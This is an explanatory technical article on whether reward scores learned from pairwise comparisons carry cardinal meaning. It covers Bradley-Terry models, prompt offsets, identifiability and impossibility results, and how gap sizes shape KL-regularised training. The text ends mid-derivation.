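# Using ordinal preference rewards for decisions that need cardinal magnitudes

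## What does a reward score learned from comparisons measure?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward score, which predicts how people would judge the answer. Companies that build language models use reward models to train them and to select good text for further training. Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which an annotator (a person, or an AI system standing in for one) marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Some annotators also mark how much better it is, but developers usually keep only which answer won, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method.

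Developers treat learned reward scores as ordinary numbers. They add a score for helpfulness to a score for safety, or have a system refuse when a score falls below a cut-off. They compare the score of a poem with the score of a tax calculation to decide which to keep as training data, and they average scores over outcomes that include a few very bad ones. In doing so, they assume that the differences between scores have meaningful sizes, or that a given score means the same thing for every prompt. A comparison records which response is better but not by how much, so whether these assumptions hold depends on how the training procedure turns comparisons into scores.

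### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect prompts and have the model write several answers to each. Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. One answer recommends cold water and a little detergent, and another recommends bleach. If an annotator prefers the detergent answer, the developers add the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer to the dataset as one record.

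The developers then turn a language model into a reward model. In the usual design, which Lambert describes, a small extra layer converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Training adjusts the network until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones.

The language model that the developers want to improve is called the policy, meaning a distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts probability towards the answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their original values. With a larger β, the same movement requires a larger gain in reward. *Lecture 6*, which accompanies Lambert's book,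 presents preference pairs, reward model and penalised optimisation as the classic form of RLHF; developers now run many rounds of feedback and optimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) merged the reward model and the policy training into one step, in which the policy is trained directly on the pairs and its own probabilities imply a reward score for every answer.

Scores are also useful without reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, developers generate several answers to each prompt, keep those with high scores and fine-tune the model on them. They can keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers across all prompts (pooled selection). Best-of-n sampling uses scores when a user sends a request. The system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model.

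### Ordinal and cardinal scales

The finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. The runner in first place beat the runner in second, but the places don't show whether the margin was a hundredth of a second or a minute. Replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 10, 500 would lose no information, because the order would be the same.

Temperature in degrees Celsius gives the relative size of differences as well as an order. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is twice a rise from 10 to 15, and this is still true after conversion to Fahrenheit. Ratios of the readings themselves change with the conversion. 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 10, because the zero point is a convention, and the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Length has a true zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit. Temperature and length are both cardinal, meaning that one difference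 can be twice another.

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, made this precise by classifying scales according to which transformations preserve their information. An ordinal scale keeps all its information under any increasing transformation. An interval scale, such as Celsius, does so only under changes of the form ax + b with a positive, and a ratio scale, such as length, only under multiplication by a positive constant. Stevens drew a rule about statistics from this classification. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) puts the argument, inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion about length should not depend on which of them a researcher used.

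The rule matters when someone takes an average. Three answers with scores of 1, 1 and 9 have a higher mean than three answers with a score of 3 each (3.67 against 3). Taking the square root of every score keeps the ranking of single answers but reverses the order of the means (1.67 against 1.73). If the scores are only ordinal, both sets of scores are equally valid, and there is no fact about which group is better on average. The medians keep their order under any increasing transformation, because the middle item stays in the middle.

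Stevens accepted that taking means of ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and he did not want to outlaw it. He thought the error depends on how unequal the scale's steps are. The wider implications of his classification are still disputed, according to *Measurement in Science*, an encyclopedia survey of the philosophy of measurement. The survey's example of doubtful steps is a questionnaire on which people rate their agreement from 1 to 7, where moving from 5 to 6 may not take the same increase in conviction as moving from 6 to 7.

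### The Bradley-Terry model

A single comparison yields only an order. Sizes enter when annotators disagree, or when the same annotator would choose differently on another day, because then there is a frequency with which one answer beats another. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in 1952 that converts such frequencies into scores. Every item has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, and then divides the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength, the formula becomes

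P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Its only input is the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap.

Reward models learn by minimising a loss built from this formula. For a prompt x with a chosen and a rejected answer, the loss on that pair is

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

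and training lowers its average over all pairs in the dataset. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong: a gap of −1 costs 1.31.

| Reward gap between A and B | Probability that A wins | Odds that A wins | Loss if the annotator chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.13 |
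| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 | 0.05 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between A and B is the log-odds that A wins a comparison against B: r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that A wins. Each extra point of reward for A multiplies its odds of winning by e, about 2.72.

Training sets the gap between two answers' scores according to how often annotators prefer one to the other. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 73 choose A. If g is A's score minus the other answer's score, the average loss is −0.73 log σ(g) − 0.27 log(1 − σ(g)). Its slope is σ(g) − 0.73, which is zero when the predicted win rate, σ(g), equals the observed rate of 0.73. The gap is then log(73/27), or about 0.99. If 88 annotators had chosen A, the gap would be log(88/12), or about 1.99.

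The model also relies on a strong assumption that gaps in score add up. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A must beat C 88 percent of the time. The verdicts themselves don't guarantee this, but assuming it makes it possible to get distances between answers from data that record only wins and losses.

The Bradley-Terry model originally rated a fixed set of competitors, each of whom played repeatedly. The theory for that setting is fairly complete. Proofs that the data determine the scores go back to 1957, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), which also cites a later procedure that recovers the scores of N players from on the order of N log³ N comparisons. The same paper points out that these theorems do not transfer directly to reward modelling, where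 a single network has to score every combination of prompt and answer. The network rarely has 100 verdicts on one pair of answers, and for a new pair it has none. The gap between the two scores is then an extrapolation from other pairs, which estimates how a vote on the new pair would go.

If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, the scores of answers to a single prompt are cardinal. The data also fix the unit, since doubling every score would change a predicted win rate of 73 percent to 88 percent, which the data would contradict. Someone who trusts the model's ordering of answers, but not the logistic curve that converts score differences into win rates, can treat the scores only as ordinal. Even if the curve is right, log-odds need not measure importance, because 95 annotators in 100 may agree about a misplaced comma and just as many about a dangerous dose.

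### The prompt offset

Take any reward model r and add to all its scores a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the new gap is

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The offset c(x) cancels, so every predicted win rate and the loss on every pair stay the same. The offset can also differ between prompts. One could add 40 to the score of every answer to a prompt about carpets and subtract 7 from the score of every answer to a request for a poem, and the model would fit the comparison data equally well. Scores from pairwise training therefore have a separate arbitrary zero for each prompt, unlike Celsius temperatures, which all share one.

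*Direct Preference Optimization* treats all reward functions that differ only in this way as one class. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates the definition: two rewards are equivalent if their difference is some function of the prompt alone. Members of a class give the same preference probabilities, which is the cancellation above. They also lead to the same policy under KL-regularised training. To see why, one needs the formula for the best policy under the penalty, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

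π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator for every answer and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the fraction does not change.

A trained network still gives each prompt a definite score level, but the pairwise loss does not constrain that level. It comes from the network's starting weights and from how the network generalises. The level may carry useful information about the prompt, but only experiments can show whether it does. Nobody can interpret a single score in isolation. A score of 4.2 is not a probability that the answer is good, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that routing requests between models, or blocking unsafe outputs, requires an additional calibration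 step that converts scores into probabilities.

A worked example in Lambert's chapter on rejection sampling makes the effect of an offset easy to follow. It has five prompts with four scored answers each:

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
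| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Keeping the best answer to each prompt selects one answer per prompt, while keeping the five best answers overall selects two for prompt 3 and none for prompt 5. Suppose all four scores for prompt 5 were 0.3 higher. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt could not detect this change, and the best answer to each prompt would stay the same. But the five best answers overall would now include two answers to prompt 5, with new scores of 0.9 and 0.8. These would replace the only answer kept for prompt 1 and the second answer kept for prompt 3.

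### What each decision requires of the scores

Stevens's test, which changes the scores in some way and checks whether the result changes, works for decisions as well as statistics. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) applies it to prompt offsets, which are constants added to every score for a given prompt. An offset does not affect comparisons within a prompt or best-of-n, and it cancels when policies are ranked by their mean scores on identical prompts. It does change which answers clear a global threshold and which make the top fraction of a pool.

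The same test applies to other changes. Rescaling multiplies all scores by a positive constant. Bending applies a curve, such as a cube or a logarithm, that keeps the order of the scores but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them. One decision in the table uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome across a given fraction of the worst cases, such as the mean score of the worst 5 percent of a policy's answers.

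| Decision | Changes of score it survives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Any increasing transformation within a prompt, even a different one for each prompt | Only the identity of the top answer matters. |
| KL-regularised training with a fixed β | Prompt offsets, but no bending or rescaling | Offsets cancel in Z(x), whereas the sizes of the gaps determine how far probability shifts. |
| Choosing an answer by a weighted sum of several scores | A separate prompt offset on each score, and one positive rescaling common to all of them | Offsets raise every answer's total equally, but rescaling one score alone changes its weight against the others. |
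| Pooled selection | One increasing transformation shared by all prompts | The kept set depends on the order of the whole pool. |
| Fixed cut-off | None, unless someone refits the cut-off | The cut-off is itself a number on the old scale. |
| Comparing policies by CVaR on one prompt | Shifting and positive rescaling | CVaR is a mean, and bending the scale can reverse the order of two means. |

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski observe that benchmarks such as RewardBench check whether a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt in the order that people prefer. Cubing every score, or adding the same random number to all of a prompt's scores, would not change a model's accuracy on that check. A perfect result is therefore enough to justify using the scores for best-of-n, but not for any of the other five decisions.

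## How much can comparisons reveal about the size of a preference?

A developer who wants to average or trade off reward scores needs to know whether more comparisons, or a better algorithm, would determine the sizes of the gaps between scores. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) gives a general way to answer such questions. The method is to assume that a true reward function generates the data, then find which other reward functions would have generated exactly the same data. No algorithm can tell these functions apart, however much data it has. A use of the learned reward is safe if all of them lead to the same decision.

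Suppose the true rewards of answers A, B and C are 0, 1 and 5, and an annotator who never makes mistakes ranks them. Rewards of 0, 4 and 5 would produce the same ranking. Best-of-n picks C in both cases, so the ambiguity does no harm. But a developer might have to choose between a policy that always gives B and one that gives A or C with equal probability. The ranking doesn't show which policy is better, because the mixed policy's average reward is 2.5, which is higher than B's reward if B is worth 1 and lower if B is worth 4.

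Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object keeps that ambiguity. If a pipeline first reduces its votes to a ranking, no later step can recover the sizes of the preferences.

### Why an annotator's mistakes carry information

Skalse and colleagues study comparisons between trajectories, which are sequences of steps with a reward at each step. A language model's answer is a trajectory that starts at the prompt and adds one token per step. They consider one annotator who never errs and another whose errors follow a Boltzmann distribution, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap multiplied by a known constant.

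An annotator who makes mistakes reveals more about the size of a preference than one who never does. If A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, a Boltzmann annotator, who sometimes errs, picks B 73 percent of the time. If B is worth 4, that rises to 98 percent. An annotator who never errs picks B every time in both cases, so the votes are identical.

The table gives their results for unlimited data. It omits the rewards of steps that can never occur, which the data also leave open.

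| What the annotator compares | Errors | What the data leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Partial sequences | Boltzmann | Nothing |
| Complete sequences | Boltzmann | A constant added to every sequence's total, and how each total divides among the steps |
| Partial sequences | None | At least the unit; in some environments, everything except the order of the step rewards and their zero point |
| Complete sequences | None | At least the unit, the common constant and the division among steps |
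| Lotteries over complete sequences | None | The unit, the common constant and the division among steps |

Noisy comparisons of partial sequences determine even the zero point of the reward, because they include comparisons between a single step and an empty sequence. Noisy comparisons of complete sequences leave one constant undetermined, which is the same for all sequences because the comparisons include sequences with different starting points. In RLHF, annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant.

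These results depend on two assumptions, which Skalse and colleagues state. The first is that the data are infinite, so the learner knows the exact win rate for every pair. The second is that the errors have exactly the Boltzmann form. Many other kinds of error would not reveal sizes in this way. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study learning from demonstrations instead of comparisons. They think that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error. It then matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward.

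### Choices between lotteries

Error-free choices can also reveal sizes if the options include lotteries, which are gambles with known outcomes and probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's choices between lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, one can assign a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average. One of these conditions, independence, requires that if someone prefers lottery P to lottery Q, and each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery, they prefer the mixture containing P.

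To measure the value of answer B, one can set A at 0 and C at 1, then vary the odds of a lottery between A and C until the person is indifferent between the lottery and getting B for certain. If that happens at an 80 percent chance of C and a 20 percent chance of A, B is worth 0.8, which matches rewards of 0, 4 and 5 for A, B and C. With rewards of 0, 1 and 5, the person would be indifferent at a 20 percent chance of C. The method determines the values up to a choice of zero and unit, as with temperatures in Celsius, and needs no assumption about errors.

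This scale suits the choice between policies, because a policy that samples its answers is a lottery over answers. Economists have long disputed whether it also measures strength of preference, and Baccelli and Mongin (2016) reconstruct the debate in *Choice-based cardinal utility*. If a person with utility function u prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y, then u(w) + u(z) > u(x) + u(y), and therefore u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). Many participants concluded that the person prefers w to x more than they prefer y to z. But someone may value B at 0.8 because B is nearly as good as C, or because they dislike gambling, and their choices between lotteries do not separate these explanations.

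Lottery choices are also hard to collect. Baccelli and Mongin describe experiments from 1957 in which Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel needed an event that people considered exactly as likely to happen as not. Subjects seemed to favour one side of a fair coin, and either odd or even numbers on a die, so the experimenters engraved a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ. Their data still didn't settle whether people maximise expected utility.

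### An impossibility theorem for ranking models

A developer chooses between whole models, each of which answers many prompts. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model in a feasible set if its data only record which of two answers is better. They consider a single developer's preferences, so the result doesn't depend on disagreement between people.

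The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, model 2 writes the better poem, and the models are otherwise identical. Here are two developers who agree on both of these points, with numbers added for illustration:

| | Advantage of model 1 on the medical question | Advantage of model 2 on the poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
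| Developer I | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Developer II | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

Both developers would label every pair of answers the same way, so their datasets are identical. Any algorithm must then return the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them. More labels of the same kind would not help, and neither would lotteries between answers to a single prompt, because the two preferences in the proof agree on those too. Only a choice that involves both prompts can show how much the medical question matters relative to the poem.

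Another of their theorems (A.2 in the paper) states what one has to know to rank models. If a preference over models meets the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, some reward function r represents it, and the value of a model is its average reward on each prompt, summed over prompts. Two reward functions represent the same ranking of models exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x),

with a single positive number a for all prompts. The term b(x) is a prompt offset, which can take any value, but the unit a has to be the same everywhere. Multiplying only the rewards for the medical question by 10 would leave every comparison between its answers unchanged, but it could reverse the ranking of the models.

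The theorem has no practical consequence if some feasible model is best on every prompt, since the developer can then choose that model without weighing prompts against each other. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs between prompts by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimization. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. This doesn't prove that the trade-off was unavoidable, since another available model might have improved on every prompt.

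Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, estimate how costly the missing information can be. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which prompt. There are far more prompts than the model can tell apart, so it must use one strategy for many of them. Their example, with numbers filled in, has three strategies and three prompts that the model cannot distinguish:

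| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C is best overall, but it comes second on every prompt. Standard RLHF in this setting in effect gives a strategy 2 points for each prompt where it ranks first and 1 point for each where it ranks second, so A wins with 4 points to C's 3. If C were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, the rankings would be the same, but A would be the best choice. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm that learns only from error-free rankings, there are cases where the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the algorithm's grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. Adding a small number of numerical ratings can keep this ratio below a constant.

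They suggest that careful reasoning resembles strategy C. A model that backtracks to recheck its work does well across many problems, but its answer looks needlessly long when the problem was easy. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro as a simulated annotator and gave it pairs of correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, to 50 questions, mostly from mathematics and reasoning tests. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs.

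### When do choice frequencies define a utility?

Both impossibility results assume that the data contain no errors, so they may not hold when annotators make mistakes. If annotators choose with Boltzmann errors and vote repeatedly on each pair, developer I will pick the better medical answer 99.995 percent of the time and the better poem 73 percent of the time, while developer II will show the reverse pattern. Because their data would differ, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each dataset could identify the right model for each developer. This works only if a preference gap of a given size affects win rates in the same way on every prompt, and if there are enough votes to estimate those rates.

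Researchers have proposed several models of how gaps affect choices. L. L. Thurstone suggested in 1927 that each item produces an impression that varies from moment to moment, and that people choose the item with the stronger one. If the variation is normally distributed, this gives an S-shaped curve slightly different from the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry formula. R. Duncan Luce derived that formula in 1959 from the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. The two curves differ most when choices are nearly certain. Under the logistic curve, a 99 percent win rate implies a gap 4.6 times as large as a 73 percent win rate does, but only 3.8 times as large under the normal curve.

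One doesn't have to know the curve in advance, at least in theory. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, define a utility function by the requirement that a beats b at least as often as c beats d exactly when

u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Moving terms across the inequality gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). So if a beats b at least as often as c beats d, then a must beat c at least as often as b beats d. Davidson and Marschak call this the quadruple condition, and choice frequencies alone are enough to test it. They show that when the options form a continuous range, the condition is also sufficient for such a utility to exist. The economist Gérard Debreu reached a similar result under different continuity assumptions in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. The resulting utility is unique up to a shift and a positive rescaling. For example,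 c is halfway between a and b if a beats c as often as c beats b, whatever the shape of the curve.

These results hold only if win rates depend solely on differences in utility. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers the case where some answers are harder to judge than others. It shows that if each answer has its own average reward and its own spread of judgements, pairwise comparisons cannot determine both. The paper addresses this by adding data on how often each answer exceeds two fixed quality thresholds. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), which deals with an unknown curve relating utility differences to win rates, avoids the problem by using comparisons only to estimate which of two policies is better, not by how much.

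Data can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and still fail to determine the relevant sizes. Zhao and colleagues consider annotators who choose answer i over answer j with probability u(i) / (u(i) + u(j)), where u is the utility that the developer wants to maximise. This is a Bradley-Terry model whose learned score is the logarithm of u. Multiplying all utilities for one prompt by 1,000 changes none of its win rates, so the data cannot show how much that prompt matters. Zhao and colleagues prove that under this model the worst-case loss factor grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies. These choices also satisfy the quadruple condition, with log u in the role of the utility. Passing that test therefore shows that choices fit some scale of differences, but averages on that scale may still rank policies wrongly.

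### Most pairs have only one label

As Whitfill and Slocum point out, a pair typically gets a single verdict, which cannot show whether the winner would get 60 or 99 votes out of 100. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs. If answers with a certain flaw lose 73 of 100 comparisons, each on a different prompt, the model can learn a reward gap of about 1 for that flaw. However, *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

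Pooling also hides differences within the pool. The 73 wins could come from 100 pairs that would each split 73 to 27, or from 46 pairs on which everyone would agree and 54 on which votes would split evenly, giving 46 + 27 wins. In the second case, a network that cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair gives every pair a gap of 1, although none has that gap. More data would correct this only if it included features or repeated votes that separated the two kinds.

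### Near-certain choices

The log-odds formula has no finite value for a unanimous vote. If A wins all 100 comparisons with B, a larger gap always fits the data better. The score a network assigns then depends on when training stops, any penalty for large scores, and what the network has learned from other pairs.

Nearly unanimous votes give a finite but imprecise estimate of the gap. A true win rate of 99 percent corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and 99.9 percent to a gap of 6.9. An answer with a 99 percent win rate would win 100 votes in a row 37 percent of the time, and one with a 99.9 percent win rate would do so 90 percent of the time, so 100 straight wins barely distinguish the two gaps. At a 99 percent win rate, it would take about 2,000 votes to estimate the gap as precisely as 100 votes do at 73 percent.

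Davidson and Marschak's 1958 theory infers differences in utility from how often a person chooses one option over another, and it assumes that no option wins every time. They explain this assumption with an example about money. A person will always choose 6 cents over 5 cents, and thousands of dollars over nothing. If equal frequencies mean equal differences in utility, the extra cent is worth as much as the thousands of dollars, which they call "intuitively absurd". They suggested excluding choices that people always make the same way, but had not worked out how to change the axioms. For a reward model, this would exclude comparisons in which one response has an error so serious that every annotator rejects it.

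### Visible differences and important differences

Unlimited votes would make the log-odds precise, but they still would not measure importance. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerously wrong medical advice would each produce an answer that beats the original nearly every time. The win rate reflects how easily people see which answer is better, and people can reliably spot a typo even if they barely care about it.

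A choice between lotteries could show how much more one improvement is worth than the other. Suppose a developer would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing the medical error to be certain of fixing the typo. On the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale, avoiding the medical error is then worth 10,000 times as much as fixing the typo. Whitfill and Slocum instead propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better answer. Economists face the same distinction when they use choices to judge how well off people are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that optimising a learned preference reward is not welfare analysis unless there is a reason to interpret that reward as a measure of welfare.

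Important differences can also be hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are equally good from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as a subtle factual error in fluent prose. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

log-odds = d + m · (true difference in value),

where m measures how much attention the annotator gives to the relevant evidence, and d stands for habits such as favouring the first answer or a familiar format. Suppose d is zero. A difference of 10 with m = 0.05 gives a win rate of 62 percent, while a difference of 1 with m = 3 gives 95 percent. A Bradley-Terry model would treat the less important difference as six times the size of the more important one.

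Xing proves that choice frequencies cannot separate value, attention and habit. Even if habits play no role, any set of values that agrees with the majority on each pair fits the data perfectly, because differences in attention can account for the size of each majority. If attention can vary freely between pairs, noisy comparisons therefore contain no more information about the size of a preference than error-free ones.

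Uneven attention can also change the order of the scores. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C. A wins 60 percent of votes against B and 60 percent against C, while B wins 88 percent against C because their difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair. But the Bradley-Terry model requires the score gap between A and C to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and its best fit to these numbers places B above A.

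Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If gaps add up, the log-odds around any closed loop of models, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, must sum to zero. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, no set of scores could represent 4.2 percent of the variation in log-odds, measured as a weighted sum of squares. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 percent on average, and would produce 4.2 percent or more less than 1 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore not exactly right for these votes, although it captures most of the pattern. Xing cautions that the votes combine many prompts and annotators, which could create the same inconsistency even if every annotator paid attention. Even a perfect fit would not show that the scores measure value, since a consistent taste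 for familiar formats also produces gaps that add up.

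## Does training on a single reward already depend on the size of the gaps?

The uncertainty about the size of reward gaps would matter less if training used only the order of the scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only needs to get the order right. Developers use reward models to find good answers, and the best answer stays the best under any increasing transformation of the scores. On this view, a reward model can get every win rate wrong and still identify the best answer, as long as it ranks answers correctly.

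### The case for order alone

Sun and colleagues want a reward model to be order-consistent, meaning that it gives the better of any two answers the higher score. Nobody can observe which answer is truly better, so they use annotators' labels and assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when the true difference is larger. The Bradley-Terry model is one case of this assumption, but the proof does not need its particular curve. They show that a model that reproduces almost all the labels will also order most pairs correctly, provided the annotators are nearly always right.

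This led them to a simpler training method, which splits each comparison into two records, labels the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and the answer. The score is the classifier's log-odds, which reflect how likely an answer is to win against a random opponent. The gap between two scores no longer has to equal the log-odds of one answer beating the other.

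They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs with six open language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models served as the annotators, with 5 to 38 percent of the labels wrong. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and the annotator model scored the pick. The classifier generally did better, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

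They also had the simulated annotators compare answers to different prompts, and reward models trained on these pairs picked better answers than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that two random answers to one prompt are often about equally good, which makes mistakes likely, whereas answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In its example with normally distributed quality, annotators label 67 percent of pairs correctly, and 78 percent if the spread of quality doubles. The benefit was greatest when the same-prompt pairs were very similar, and it shrank when each pair consisted of the best and worst of ten answers. The experiment does not show that people can compare answers to different prompts this well, because a simulated annotator already has a number for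 every answer and can compare a poem with a tax calculation as easily as it compares two poems.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so these experiments could not have detected any harm from wrong gap sizes. Sun and colleagues chose best-of-n partly because reinforcement learning would have required fine-tuning a separate language model for each of the 12,000 setups.

### How gaps become probabilities

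Order would be enough for reinforcement learning too if the policy could put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The KL penalty stops it from doing so. In the formula for the best policy given earlier, each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model and u is the reward used in training, either the raw score r or some transformation of it. This is known as exponential tilting. For two answers to the same prompt, it gives

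π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) = exp((u(x, A) − u(x, B))/β) · π₀(A|x) / π₀(B|x).

A prompt offset cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, but the size of the gap between them determines how much training changes their relative odds. Suppose answers A, B and C start out equally likely and β is 1. With rewards of 0, 1 and 5, the best policy gives C 97.5 percent of the time and B 1.8 percent. With rewards of 0, 4 and 5, which have the same order, it gives C 73 percent of the time and B 27 percent. Adjusting β cannot turn one policy into the other, because it scales all the gaps by the same factor.

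Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the formula to argue that raw Bradley-Terry scores give too much weight to small improvements in good answers. In their example, one answer beats a reference answer 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.9 percent, so their scores are 4.6 and 6.9 points above the reference. Because of this 2.3-point gap, training on the raw scores at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by e^2.3, or about 10. Wang and colleagues point out that a person would see little difference between the two answers if the reference is already good.

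They also doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell such answers apart. The analysis by Sun and colleagues gives a reason for this doubt. A small error in a predicted win rate p produces an error in the reward gap roughly 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. This factor is 4 at a win rate of 50 percent and about 100 at 99 percent.

### When the KL penalty stops binding

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), Azar, Rowland and colleagues show that a fixed penalty restrains the policy less as preferences approach certainty, because the gap grows. A unanimous preference for A over B implies an infinite gap, so the tilting formula gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

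Small samples make this worse. If 80 percent of annotators would prefer A, three random annotators will all choose A about half the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues think direct preference optimization is especially vulnerable because it fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model. In standard RLHF, the reward model usually underfits unanimous labels, which keeps the gaps finite and the policy closer to its starting point. How far the policy moves then depends on both what annotators preferred and how developers regularised the reward model.

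Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the win rate. The policy maximises the probability that its answer beats one drawn from a fixed comparison distribution, minus the KL penalty. Each answer's reward then lies between 0 and 1, so training to the optimum multiplies the relative odds of two answers by at most e^(1/β). That limit is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

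The limit holds for the ideal objective, but *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that it can fail when IPO learns from a fixed dataset. If the data compare only two answers, the loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities but doesn't constrain the probability of a third answer. Training can move probability to the third answer even if the starting model almost never gives it, and the KL divergence can then grow without bound.

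### Rewarding answers for beating a reference

Wang and colleagues keep the usual RLHF procedure and change only the reward. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. The policy they want is the starting model restricted to good answers, in the sense of a conditional probability. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, good) ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y).

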